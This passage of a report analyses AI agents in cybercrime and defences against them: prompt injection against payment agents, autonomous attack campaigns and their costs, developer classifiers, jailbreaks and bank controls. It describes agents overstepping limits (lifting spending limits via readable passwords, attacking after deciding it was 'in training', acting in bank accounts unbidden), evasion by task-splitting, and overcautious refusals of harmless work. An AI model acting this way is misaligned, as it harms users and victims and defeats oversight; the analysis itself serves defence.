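Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested a system of this kind in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The system completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark, with a guarantee against attacks that its rules covered, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Microsoft has developed a similar approach, FIDES, which tracks where information came from and restricts what the agent can do with it.

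Some of that loss is hard to avoid, because a fixed plan removes part of an agent's advantage over a script. If the discount code works only after the shopper selects a particular colour, a system with a fixed plan may miss the discount. One that can revise its plan after reading the page will find it, but outside text then has some influence over what the agent does.

A simpler arrangement lets the model read and plan as usual but checks each action before it takes effect. In an example from *NOMOS*, a user asks an agent to pay a bill, but the file contains an instruction to send money to somebody else. The check allows transfers only to recipients the user has named or paid before. It doesn't need to interpret the text, so it blocks the payment even if the instruction is disguised.

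The same rule would presumably block payment of a genuine first bill from a new plumber if the account number appeared only in the bill. It also does not check the reference line, so it allows a transfer to a familiar recipient even if that line contains private data.

### Limits on payments

A spending limit is easy to understand and to enforce outside the model. With a limit of £40, the agent can't buy a £100 gift card, whatever it has read. But if the kettle costs £25, the limit alone wouldn't stop the agent from also buying a £10 gift card. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told SC Media that the websites his company found may have asked for small sums partly to stay within agents' limits.

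Restricting who can receive money is a stronger defence. In Uchibeke's tests with a short list of approved recipients, models without the fixed check sent money to someone else in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, this never happened in 69,297 runs, and 25,370 of those runs still included a successful payment. Allowing for attacks from the same participant, Uchibeke puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.38% per session.

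The attackers in this contest typed their messages to the agent, whereas a prompt injection arrives in something the agent reads. This should matter little for a check that covers only the payment. The short list of recipients is a more serious difference, because it suits a company that pays the same few suppliers every month, but somebody who wants the cheapest kettle from any shop can't list the seller in advance.

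Fixed rules were also more dependable than a second AI model in the wallet tests. A list of approved recipients blocked the fraudulent deposit that both Claude models proposed. In a scripted version of the same attack, two versions of a language-model check allowed the deposit.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) explains which rules a program can enforce. A program can check whether money went to a particular account, but not whether the recipient was someone the user dislikes. It can also check a rule like "one kettle for up to £40", provided the harness records the rule as data.

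Many harnesses record the user's permission only in the conversation. Hua and colleagues tested a system that reviews an agent's records after the event. It detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when the harness recorded permissions and other security details in a structured form. The false alarm rate was 6.7% without the structured records and 7.4% with them.

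### Confirmation by the user

The last chance to stop the gift card purchase is just before the agent pays. Banker recommends human approval for every financial transaction. This would return the agent to the second of Visa's four steps, where it prepares the purchase and the user confirms the payment.

The screen has to show what the user is approving. In Unit 42's hypothetical case, the screen shows only the total, and the agent may explain the extra money as tax or fees. A user who sees "kettle, £25" and "gift card for another person, £10" is much more likely to notice the extra purchase. Payment companies are also developing signed authorisations that let a seller or bank check what the user agreed to.

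Approving one purchase is quick, but a person whose agent makes thirty small purchases a day might soon approve them without reading them, or turn the requests off. Requiring approval only for new sellers or larger amounts would reduce the interruptions, but it would let through small frauds by familiar sellers.

An agent may also be able to approve a payment itself. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which agents running on ten leading models had access to one-time passwords sent to the user's email. Nine of the ten bypassed the user's policies and lifted the spending limits. A one-time password shows that a person approved a payment only if the agent can't read it, so it should go to a device or app the agent doesn't control.

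## How much the agents do and what they change

The claim that AI has transformed cybercrime depends on agents that criminals run themselves, because hijacked agents have caused few known losses. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, from a large security company, makes a strong version of the claim, that AI once helped attackers prepare but now runs the operation. Some of the year's thefts fit that description, but investigators publish the cases they find most striking. A study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned gives a better idea of what is typical.

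### A year of banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined accounts that had used Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had found these accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned more accounts during the year, but the researchers included only those whose activity they could follow in enough detail. They summarised each account's activity and matched the actions in each summary to MITRE ATT&CK. The 13,873 matched actions covered 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's broader tactics.

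Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the accounts (67.3%) used AI to prepare for an attack, for example by writing malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between systems inside a network they had entered, and copying data out made up 2.8% of the recorded actions. Although 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, which is agent software, many of them used it mainly for programming.

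The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up ratings of how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Risk formulas often multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero, even for someone who has built working malware but has no known victim. Adding the factors avoids this, but a high score then means that an account is worrying, not necessarily that its attacks succeeded.

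The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Requests to search for valid user accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while requests for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get into a system, fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations with less effort.

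The researchers accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. This is a serious problem, because if Anthropic got better at noticing and documenting intruders inside networks, the share of risky accounts would rise even if criminals had changed nothing. The researchers also say that more people are using AI for attacks. That may well be true, but a selected part of one company's bans isn't enough evidence to establish it.

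### Why the number of techniques means less

Security teams have traditionally judged attackers partly by how many techniques they use. A group that could write malware, steal passwords, hide its traces and empty a database probably had money and several specialists. The median account in the study used 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues say might have indicated a mature, well-funded operation five years ago. The count now reflects the model's abilities as much as the user's. According to Anthropic, the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

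The number of techniques is also only weakly related to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in the number of techniques account for only about 7% of the variation in risk. The correlation for technical skill was similar, at 0.28, after the researchers removed skill from the risk score to avoid comparing it with itself.

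The suspected Chinese spies who used Claude against about 30 organisations used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. This group stood out because its software let the model link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. MITRE ATT&CK has no entry for this because it lists individual actions, not who or what chooses them.

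Using AI to move around inside a network was the best single marker of a dangerous account. The 54 accounts that did this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The gap is fairly modest, and part of it may come from the scoring method, which gives more points when the model contributes more. The gap is also likely to shrink as ordinary criminals start to ask for the same help.

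### Measuring autonomy

Anthropic's study shows what people used the model for but not how closely they supervised it. Records from criminals' own systems are more useful for judging supervision. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) uses information from operators' control panels to examine a penetration-testing agent that criminals have adopted. Mousicos (2026), in *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals*, reports that in one campaign the agents produced more than 400,000 messages across 292 targets, or roughly 1,400 per target, and the attacker sent no instructions after the initial setup.

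The table sets this campaign beside others for which investigators have published comparable figures.

| Campaign | Orders from people | Model cost | Targets | Known successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Mostly approvals between stages | Unknown | About 30 organisations | A handful |
| Online retailers, 2026 | 1,951 | $12,000 to $18,000 (estimate) | 105 attack projects in six days | At least 27 companies |
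| BabidiGhost, first server | 1,801 | Unknown | More than 50 organisations and datasets | 2 full and 3 partial breaches among the 14 examined closely |
| BabidiGhost, dashboards | Unknown | About $27 | 19,979 dashboards | 1,093 |
| Payment companies, November 2026 | A short prompt for the scans, otherwise unknown | $230.03, not including the whole attack | 26 companies scanned | 8 organisations |
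| Campaign seen by Check Point | None after setup | Unknown | 292 | Unknown |

The success rates are hard to compare. The retail operator got into about one company for every four attack projects, and BabidiGhost's agent took over one dashboard in eighteen. Gambit included partial compromises, while SOCRadar counted complete takeovers. The retail operator had also scanned many targets for weaknesses before attacking.

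The number of orders is an imperfect measure of autonomy too, because a vague request for more data counts the same as an expert's decision to enter a bank. A campaign can also look more autonomous if the count covers only one part of it. The theft from payment companies became known as a single-prompt attack, but the prompt covered only the scans, and the operator switched to a different model for the last four of the 28 scans. The agent worked without supervision during the scans. *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it exchanged nearly 125,000 messages and used its tools more than 40,000 times. *185 тысяч карт с CVV-кодами оказались в открытом доступе. Их похитили ИИ-агенты* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agent at one point doubted that it had the right to attack a real website, then wrongly concluded that it was in a training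 environment and carried on.

In July, a Check Point executive said that attacks were not yet fully autonomous hacking (Defense One, 2026). The campaign against 292 targets, which the company described in November, comes closer, but a person still chose the goal and would have had to find a way to make money from the results.

Experienced criminals may use AI more modestly. In October SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware gangs. Affiliates carry out attacks using a gang's software. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the servers also held stolen log-ins and 46 builds of the software that locks victims' files. The 8,257 messages average about 1,200 per server, fewer than Check Point's agents produced for a single target. The two companies may count messages differently, but the ransomware figure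 seems more consistent with people consulting an assistant than with agents running whole attacks.

Counts of installed software give a rough idea of how far attack agents have spread. Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted the agent it studied, of which 1,608 were still running and publicly reachable. A month later, The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reported 8,427 exposed control panels. Nine in ten had first appeared after the code-sharing site GitHub removed the software. These figures count internet addresses rather than criminals. One person can run several copies, some users may be security professionals with permission, and some copies may never have attacked anything.

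### What an attack costs

Gambit estimated the cost of the attacks on online retailers from the operator's account with a service that sells access to AI models. By 25 August, the operator had spent $7,005.71 over four weeks, or about $250 a day. Sela reports that the operator continued for three more weeks at about twice the daily volume. If the price per request stayed the same, those weeks would have cost about $10,500 and the whole campaign about $17,500. Gambit's range of $12,000 to $18,000 therefore allows for cheaper requests in the later weeks.

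Dividing that range by 600,000 card records gives a model cost of 2 to 3 cents per record. This includes spending on failed attacks but excludes servers, the operator's time and the cost of turning card numbers into money. It also leaves out cards copied at the checkout of other shops, and counting those would lower the cost per card. All 600,000 records came from two companies, so a very similar campaign could have cost the same and yielded almost nothing.

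The widely quoted $25 is the average cost of one scan. According to the operator's review, 101 completed scans cost between $3.13 and $79.31 each, with a mean of $25.46. They cost about $2,570 in all, a small part of the campaign's total cost. Dividing that total cost by the 27 companies known to have been compromised gives about $440 to $670 per victim. This estimate is probably too high, because the total covers seven weeks of attacks, while the 27 victims come from only six days.

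In the November case, Ubergizmo gives a price of about $3 per target and a total of $230.03 for 26 companies, but that total works out to about $8.85 per company. According to Faisal, the lower figure comes from 24 of the 28 scans, which cost $75.77 altogether, or $3.16 each. Antipov says the $230.03 covers all the model use charged to the operator's key, but not other parts of the attack.

The operator typically paid $3 to look for weaknesses in one company, but $8.85 is closer to what the models cost per company. Neither figure is the cost of a theft. Dividing $230 by the 737,793 stolen card numbers would be even more misleading, because SOCRadar believes that agents in a different program copied the cards.

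Even after these corrections, a scan costs very little. A thief who expects to make $50 from an ordinary small shop would not spend a day trying to break into it, but might pay $3, or even $25, to have it scanned. Cheap scans may therefore increase the risk most for organisations that used to be too small to attract a skilled attacker.

### Less skill, or old weaknesses used faster

Lotem Finkelstein, a vice-president at Check Point Research, thinks agents have changed who can commit these crimes. In Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in* (2026), he says the expertise barrier between capable attackers and everyone else "is disappearing". The best example is BabidiGhost, who could not find the agent's output files.

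VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* summarises Gambit's research on a lone attacker who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Gambit says the attacker took hundreds of millions of citizens' records. The models helped throughout, from reconnaissance to data analysis. The case is good evidence that agents save labour, but weaker evidence that they replace skill, since a lone attacker may also be an expert.

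Others see a smaller change. The online magazine teiss accepts that agents work and are spreading quickly, but says it is inaccurate to claim that AI drives most attacks worldwide. The break-ins at payment companies, like BabidiGhost's, relied on familiar mistakes. Mousicos reports that experts still think good basic security is enough to keep companies safe. On this view, agents have made it quicker to exploit weaknesses that owners should have fixed anyway.

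Conventional software can also exploit such weaknesses across many systems. The scanner described by The DFIR Report (2026) got into more than 900 systems through one known flaw, with AI in a supporting role. That is close to BabidiGhost's 1,093 dashboards, so a large number of break-ins does not by itself show that using agents changed the outcome. The attacks on retailers are stronger evidence that it did, because the agents found mostly different routes into different companies, which a scanner built for one flaw could not have done.

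The two views conflict less than they seem to. An agent that searches for old weaknesses when attackers lack the time makes those weaknesses more dangerous, even if it discovers nothing new. Basic security still works against such an agent, but an organisation that neglects it is more likely to be breached.

The evidence that agents save time is stronger than the evidence that they replace skill. BabidiGhost relied on a jailbreak that more capable criminals were already using. Experience still seems to have helped the ransomware affiliates and the Chinese spies choose targets and decide what to do with access. There is least evidence that agents help criminals make money, since nobody knows what either of the large card thefts earned.

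### Careless criminals and interested companies

Many of these cases came to light through criminals' own exposed servers, so careful criminals, who may use agents best, are largely missing from the record.

Relying on AI may make criminals easier for investigators to find. *Carding service Jerry’s Store leak exposes 345,000 stolen payment cards* (Paganini, 2026) describes a service that checked whether stolen cards still worked. Its operators used AI to help build a server, which was insecure and exposed the cards. If criminals who depend on AI for such work make this mistake more often than others, they will be overrepresented among known cases.

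Other uses of AI are almost impossible to detect. Check Point Research notes that the finished product often shows no sign of AI's involvement, and mentions a developer who used AI to produce an 88,000-line attack program. A victim who found a copy might assume that a team of programmers had written it. The evidence therefore contains biases that understate how common agents are as well as biases that overstate it.

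The companies that publish these findings have an interest in them. SOCRadar advertises its own AI agents, which it says hunt for threats "at machine speed", on the same website as its research. Finkelstein, whose company also sells security products, ends his warning by telling defenders to work at machine speed. Anthropic has reason to show that it catches criminals and that its models are capable. These interests don't make the findings false, and the companies have also published details that weaken the most dramatic claims, such as SOCRadar's count of expired cards and Anthropic's finding that few accounts used AI deep inside a network.

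Several news reports of the same case do not amount to independent confirmation. Constantin says her publication did not verify Gambit's findings. Gambit checked some of those findings on live websites, whereas Faisal reports that SOCRadar's findings on the payment companies rely entirely on material from the attacker's server. SOCRadar has not named the victims, so outsiders cannot ask them what they lost.

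Failures are harder to count than successes. The retail operator had deleted 57 of the 105 attack projects, and there is no way to know whether those went better or worse than the rest. An attempt that fails at a log-in page may leave only an entry in the victim's list of blocked requests. Anthropic's study recorded what accounts did with Claude, but not how often their attacks worked.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports tests in which models' cyber abilities doubled in six months. The Anthropic study ended in March 2026, before any of the year's large card thefts, so its low figure for activity inside networks may no longer hold.

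None of these campaigns has been properly compared with attacks made without AI. A fair test would have two groups of testers try to break into the same consenting companies, one using agents and the other using conventional software, and then compare the break-ins, hours and costs. Without such a test, it is impossible to say how many of the 27 retailers an experienced thief with older tools would have broken into anyway.

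Recorded Future counted more than 142 million stolen card records posted for sale on criminal marketplaces in 2025, 19% fewer than in 2024. The Gambit and SOCRadar cases together involved about 1.3 million cards, less than 1% of the 2025 total. The drop from 2024 to 2025 was about 33 million records, roughly 25 times the number of cards in both cases. Agents could therefore have stolen several times as many cards as investigators have found without visibly changing the annual total.

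## What AI developers can detect and stop

A criminal who uses a commercial model sends every instruction through the developer's computers, so the developer can see an attack in progress, often before the victim notices. Anthropic discovered the extortion of 17 organisations this way. But a developer sees only what passes through its own model, and a criminal who loses access to one model can look for another.

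### Refusals and classifiers

A model's trained refusals work best when the request is openly criminal. Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who used free accounts to build software for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the operator broke the work into small tasks and spread them over several sessions. Building a log-in page, for example, is ordinary web design, and that task alone may give the model no evidence of what the page is for.

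Stricter training can make a model refuse harmless requests too. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 refuses malicious programming requests much more reliably than the previous version, but Anthropic found that it also refuses more harmless ones.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check what goes into a model and what comes out, and they can block an answer the model would have given. Google lists them among its controls for Gemini, along with protections inside the model and disabling malicious accounts. In Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, classifiers check every request and everything the model reads, including files and web pages. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that when the classifiers flag a request about attack techniques, an older model with its own safeguards may answer instead.

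Anthropic divides security requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, hiding from security software, copying stolen data out | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, password attacks, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
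| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, studying malicious software | Allow |

The security classifiers do not cover several activities in this report's cases: web scraping, automated purchases, fraud without malicious software, and most financial and cryptocurrency crime. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these and does not consider others harmful. Excluding scraping and shopping is reasonable because they are usually lawful, but a classifier built to stop break-ins may not stop an agent from trying a stolen card at a checkout.

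### Harmless requests blocked by mistake

Anthropic blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that a criminal who finds a small gap in the classifiers will usually reach only low-risk material. It calls this a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives an example from June, when researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts routine programming more often.

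Before Fable's release, Anthropic invited the public to attack its safeguards. According to SC Media, about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour) and only two jailbreaks that worked on particular, simpler tasks. This is good evidence that the safeguards are hard to break, but weaker evidence that nobody has broken them, since a criminal who succeeds has no reason to tell Anthropic.

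How much the safeguards hinder honest users is harder to measure. Anthropic acknowledges that many users have called Fable's safeguards overly broad. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an account of independent tests, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge. The exam covers many subjects, so this figure does not show how often a security professional would be blocked. The rate for security work may well be higher. Anthropic tells users to expect frequent switches to the older model for such work, and it does not list cybersecurity among the categories with the fewest mistaken blocks.

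### Patterns across an account

Listing the users on a server is a routine task for its administrator. It is hard to find an innocent explanation when one account makes that request for 40 unrelated companies in a week and then asks to sort thousands of card numbers. Developers therefore also review each account's activity as a whole, including the order of the requests, the number of targets and what the user does with the results.

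This review needs a record of past conversations, but some business customers have agreements that the developer will not keep one. In a case involving biological research, Anthropic found that a platform serving researchers in countries where Claude is unavailable had used such an agreement to hide the researchers' questions.

Reviewing an account's past activity also takes time, and agents work quickly. The French-speaking hacktivist's campaign against European political organisations ran for a month on stolen API keys. In one of the break-ins that Anthropic links to suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, the attacker went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports an operation, found by Google's investigators, in which agents compromised thousands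 of log-ins in less than six hours. If a developer needs days to recognise a campaign, it probably can't protect the first victims, though it can still protect later ones.

The review can stop an attack earlier if the attacker is still building the tools for it. SiliconANGLE also reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group tried to use Gemini to design a system for automated attacks. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved, and the group did not get past trying to build the system.

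### Bans and warnings to others

People whose accounts are banned may open new ones. The biological research platform was back within days of Anthropic's ban. In a different kind of abuse, Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into Alibaba's own models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. The networks that supply such accounts serve many kinds of customer, so thieves with far fewer resources than Alibaba may be able to use them too.

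Anthropic tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them and ban each group as a whole. It may also require proof of identity when an account shows signs of unauthorised resale or of use from a country Anthropic does not serve, such as Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check.

Warning other companies can help stop parts of an operation that one developer's ban doesn't affect. The studio that ran fake dating profiles also used other companies' models, including one for creating pictures, so no single developer could see the whole business. Anthropic shared what it knew with the other AI companies and gave Apple and Google details of the apps. Developers also receive information from outside. A tip from investigators who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

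Anthropic also shares information with governments beyond anything the law may require, and has promised to notify US officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It may see a criminal write a program without learning whether anyone ran it. Victims and police can tell a developer what happened, and the developer can tell them which other organisations the same person was planning to attack.

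### Identity checks for security professionals

Security testers and attackers need help with many of the same tasks, and their requests can look identical. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by checking who the user is. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift at OpenAI from restricting what models can do to verifying who can use their most sensitive abilities. In April, OpenAI planned to extend verified access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

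OpenAI offered three levels of access with GPT-5.5. Ordinary users got the standard safeguards. Verified defenders got more precise ones, which allowed work such as analysing malicious software and checking whether an update had fixed a flaw. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was the most permissive and came with stronger checks.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also has three levels, and asks applicants to identify themselves, describe their work and confirm their own security arrangements. Individuals can apply only for the lowest level, and the US government helps review every new applicant for the highest. Members must normally let Anthropic keep records of their use to look for abuse. Anthropic may turn down organisations whose identity it can't confirm, and is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

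Anthropic aims to reply to applications for verified access within seven business days. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic approved one security researcher about three hours after Claude blocked the researcher's work. The newsletter suggests that published work tied to a known organisation helped applicants. A student, or a volunteer who maintains free software and has never given a conference talk, might find it harder to get access.

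Criminals also have reason to steal verified accounts. An identity check establishes who applied for an account, but someone else may be using it a month later. Anthropic now makes API keys at the lowest level of the programme expire every seven days, so a thief could not use one for three weeks, as happened in the ShinyHunters case. Members have until 15 December 2026 to stop using such keys entirely, after which a thief would need more than a copied key.

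Developers can help defenders without giving them direct access to the strongest model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains how Mythos 5, a version of the Fable 5 model with fewer safeguards, can run inside a security product. Customers submit their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but can't ask the model for anything else. This suits a company that wants its software fixed, but is less useful to a professional tester, who has to show a client that an intruder could get in.

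### How criminals get access anyway

Criminals advertise "uncensored" chatbots to one another, usually as subscriptions. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that most of these run on existing models rather than ones criminals built. Many are commercial models with a jailbreak and a new name, and others are modified open-weight models. Basic memberships start at a few dozen dollars, while professional services can cost thousands. Rapid7, which sells security products, considers much of the market hype and says that some sellers cheat their customers. People who don't want to pay much often default to free tools or stolen access to legitimate services.

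*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google has seen attackers steal access to paid AI services. The account's owner pays for the attacker's use, the attacker can resell the log-in, and the developer sees the activity under an honest customer's name.

One Russian-speaking criminal moved from stealing from hotel-booking companies to stealing from AI companies. The criminal planted instructions in material that an AI supplier's automated testing system would read, and the system revealed the supplier's keys to several developers' models. A follow-on campaign attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

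Resellers cause a different problem for account monitoring. Anthropic found one account that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A developer who checks such an account for suspicious patterns sees several people's work mixed together. Banning the account also cuts off customers who may have done nothing wrong beyond buying cheap access.

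Many operations use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports this about its own cases, and the attacks on online retailers also used more than one. If one model refuses part of the work, the user can take that part to another. Anthropic observed employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu doing this while trying to copy the security abilities of American models. They gave up on Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

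An open-weight model may run without any developer monitoring its use. SiliconANGLE reports that Google linked a suspected Chinese group to open-weight models running inside other organisations' hacked cloud accounts, where no AI company could monitor the prompts. Many users, however, rent an open-weight model from a company that runs it for them, and that company can cut them off. BabidiGhost's provider did so, but the operation continued.

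### Should developers restrict security abilities?

A flaw in widely used software may take months to repair everywhere, while an agent can start exploiting it within hours. Developers who restrict access to their strongest models want defenders to use them first. For this reason, Anthropic gave an early Mythos model to a small group of organisations responsible for critical software. It still blocks most users from using Fable to write code that exploits flaws, because such code helps attackers more than it helps people repairing their own systems.

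There is some evidence that developers' efforts to stop misuse work. Anthropic's September report covers nine months of misuse and found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models. However, Fable was publicly available for only about nine weeks of that period, so criminals had little time to adopt it.

The case against restrictions is that attackers have alternatives and defenders lose time. The criminals in Anthropic's report did serious damage with its less capable models, mostly through stolen log-ins and familiar weaknesses. A hospital's security team may have to wait a week for approval to check whether a flaw can be exploited, which gives an intruder time to exploit it first.

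The US government considered the bypass in the Amazon case serious enough to impose export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its tests then showed that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Blocking Fable from finding them had therefore protected very little, though it would protect more against a flaw that only Fable could find. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

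Anthropic has since moved towards this distinction by letting all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, while keeping a wide safety margin around riskier work. This seems sensible, because someone who has the source code is more likely to be responsible for it than someone scanning a stranger's server. Having the code is only a rough guide to responsibility, since anyone can download the code of free software.

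### Should developers release model weights?

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and nobody can ban them or take the copy back. This is the strongest reason to keep the weights of a highly capable model private. The jailbroken DeepSeek model in the BabidiGhost case almost never refused a request. Anthropic says that when another company trains a model on Claude's answers, the new model can acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards. It accuses seven Chinese developers of covertly doing this since February, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, which release open-weight models. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial interest in the argument as well as a security one.

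People who favour open release can point out that nobody can take an open-weight model away from a defender. Everyone who relied on Fable lost it without notice for nearly three weeks in June, whereas a security team with its own copy of Kimi could have kept working. The team can also examine stolen files or a client's private code without sending them to another company or being interrupted by a classifier. Keeping weights private has not kept criminals out either, since the extortionist of 2025 and the suspected Chinese spies both used Claude.

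Those two cases ended, however, when Anthropic banned the accounts. It could not have done that if the attackers had been running their own copies of the model.

The danger added by releasing an open-weight model depends on what criminals can already download. Another model about as capable as Kimi K2.7 would give them little they don't already have. The first open-weight model able to find security flaws that no other public model can find would be a much greater risk, and its developer would have to judge that risk correctly before releasing it.

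## Defences at websites, banks and payment networks

When a criminal runs an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI developer can cut off their access. That leaves defence to the organisations under attack and the companies that move their money, and both have less time to respond than they used to. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) quotes CERT-In's finding that agents shortened the time between first access and final damage "from days to a few hours".

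### Limiting and recognising bots

A rate limit caps the number of requests a visitor can make in a given time. The French-speaking hacktivist's agents took about 140,000 records by repeatedly querying a campaign platform's search function. If each query had returned one record, the theft would have taken about 140 days under a limit of 1,000 queries a day.

To set a rate limit, a site has to decide what counts as one visitor. Everyone in an office may share an internet address, so a strict limit per address can lock out honest customers. A limit per account does little against someone with hundreds of accounts, and the "fraud account factory" Anthropic described produced them in bulk. Rate limits also do little when the crime needs only a few requests, such as a single purchase with a stolen card.

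Behavioural detection software compares a visitor's device, timing and route through the site with those of earlier customers. Akamai's *AI Fraud and Abuse*, a white paper based on a discussion among retail and technology executives, sorts the evidence into identity (who is asking), intent (what they want) and behaviour (how they go about it). The executives recommend watching device patterns before a visitor logs in, when someone trying stolen passwords is easiest to catch. For large orders, they combine a risk rating with an extra check by the cardholder's bank.

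The white paper's main advice is to allow known good behaviour and block everything else. This was easier when automated activity at the checkout was a fairly reliable sign of trouble. A customer's shopping agent may now go straight to a product, fill in the form within a second and pay, much as a card-testing bot does. Blocking the agent loses the shop a sale. One executive in the discussion said retailers had to balance fraud checks against sales and the customer's experience.

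Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) reports that malicious transactions started by bots rose by 25% in six months, and by 40% in the United States. Visa does not separate agents from older software in these figures. There is less evidence on how much behavioural detection reduces fraud, because Akamai's white paper offers advice without measurements. In one case, HUMAN's detection software blocked every card payment by the AI browser that tried eleven cards, but the agent then paid with loyalty points.

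### Signatures for honest agents

Programs that visit websites have long sent a name with each request, but any program can copy a name. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. The company that runs the agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For each request, the agent's software uses the secret key to calculate a signature covering the site's address, the time and a number it will never use again. The site checks the signature with the public key. A thief who copies the signature can't use it on another site, or on the same site a few minutes later.

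Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, works this way, and Visa built its Trusted Agent Protocol on the same method. Visa describes the protocol as a way for shops to verify an agent's identity and intent in real time. A shop can then allow more requests from a company it trusts. If that company's agents misbehave, the shop can block them without blocking other companies' agents.

Criminals have no reason to sign their agents' requests, so their traffic is unsigned, like that of nearly all human customers. Signatures therefore help a shop admit honest agents more than they help it catch dishonest ones. If most honest agents signed, an unsigned visitor that behaved like a program would look more suspicious, but some honest agents may never sign. A hobbyist may not have registered a key, and an agent that works inside a customer's own browser can look to the site like the customer.

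### Unvetted agents in US bank accounts

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that major US banks were detecting third-party agents inside customers' accounts. Customers had generally given these agents permission and their log-in details, but most banks require people to log in themselves, so the access broke the banks' rules. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act without instruction from the customer.

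Mills relied mostly on unnamed sources and gave no count of agents or losses. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks in the article, said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both accounts could be right, since a bank may not call an agent rogue if the customer gave it access.

Morgan Stanley has begun to block third-party agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Most banks either allow read-only access or are moving towards it. This type of access, which budgeting apps have had for years, lets an agent see a balance but not move money. It removes the most direct route to theft, but a hijacked agent could still leak what it reads, and customers can't use the agent to pay bills.

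Banks also have to recognise agents before they can block them. Mills' sources said many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity. One executive had trouble telling agents apart, and telling an authorised agent from one that had got into an account without permission. Shared passwords make this harder because the bank's records show an ordinary log-in by the customer. If each agent had its own credentials, the bank could limit what that agent did and cancel its access without locking the customer out. Executives told Mills they expected customers to want agents and banks to need a middle ground. In the meantime, banks are making "day after" plans for securing accounts and restoring customers' access.

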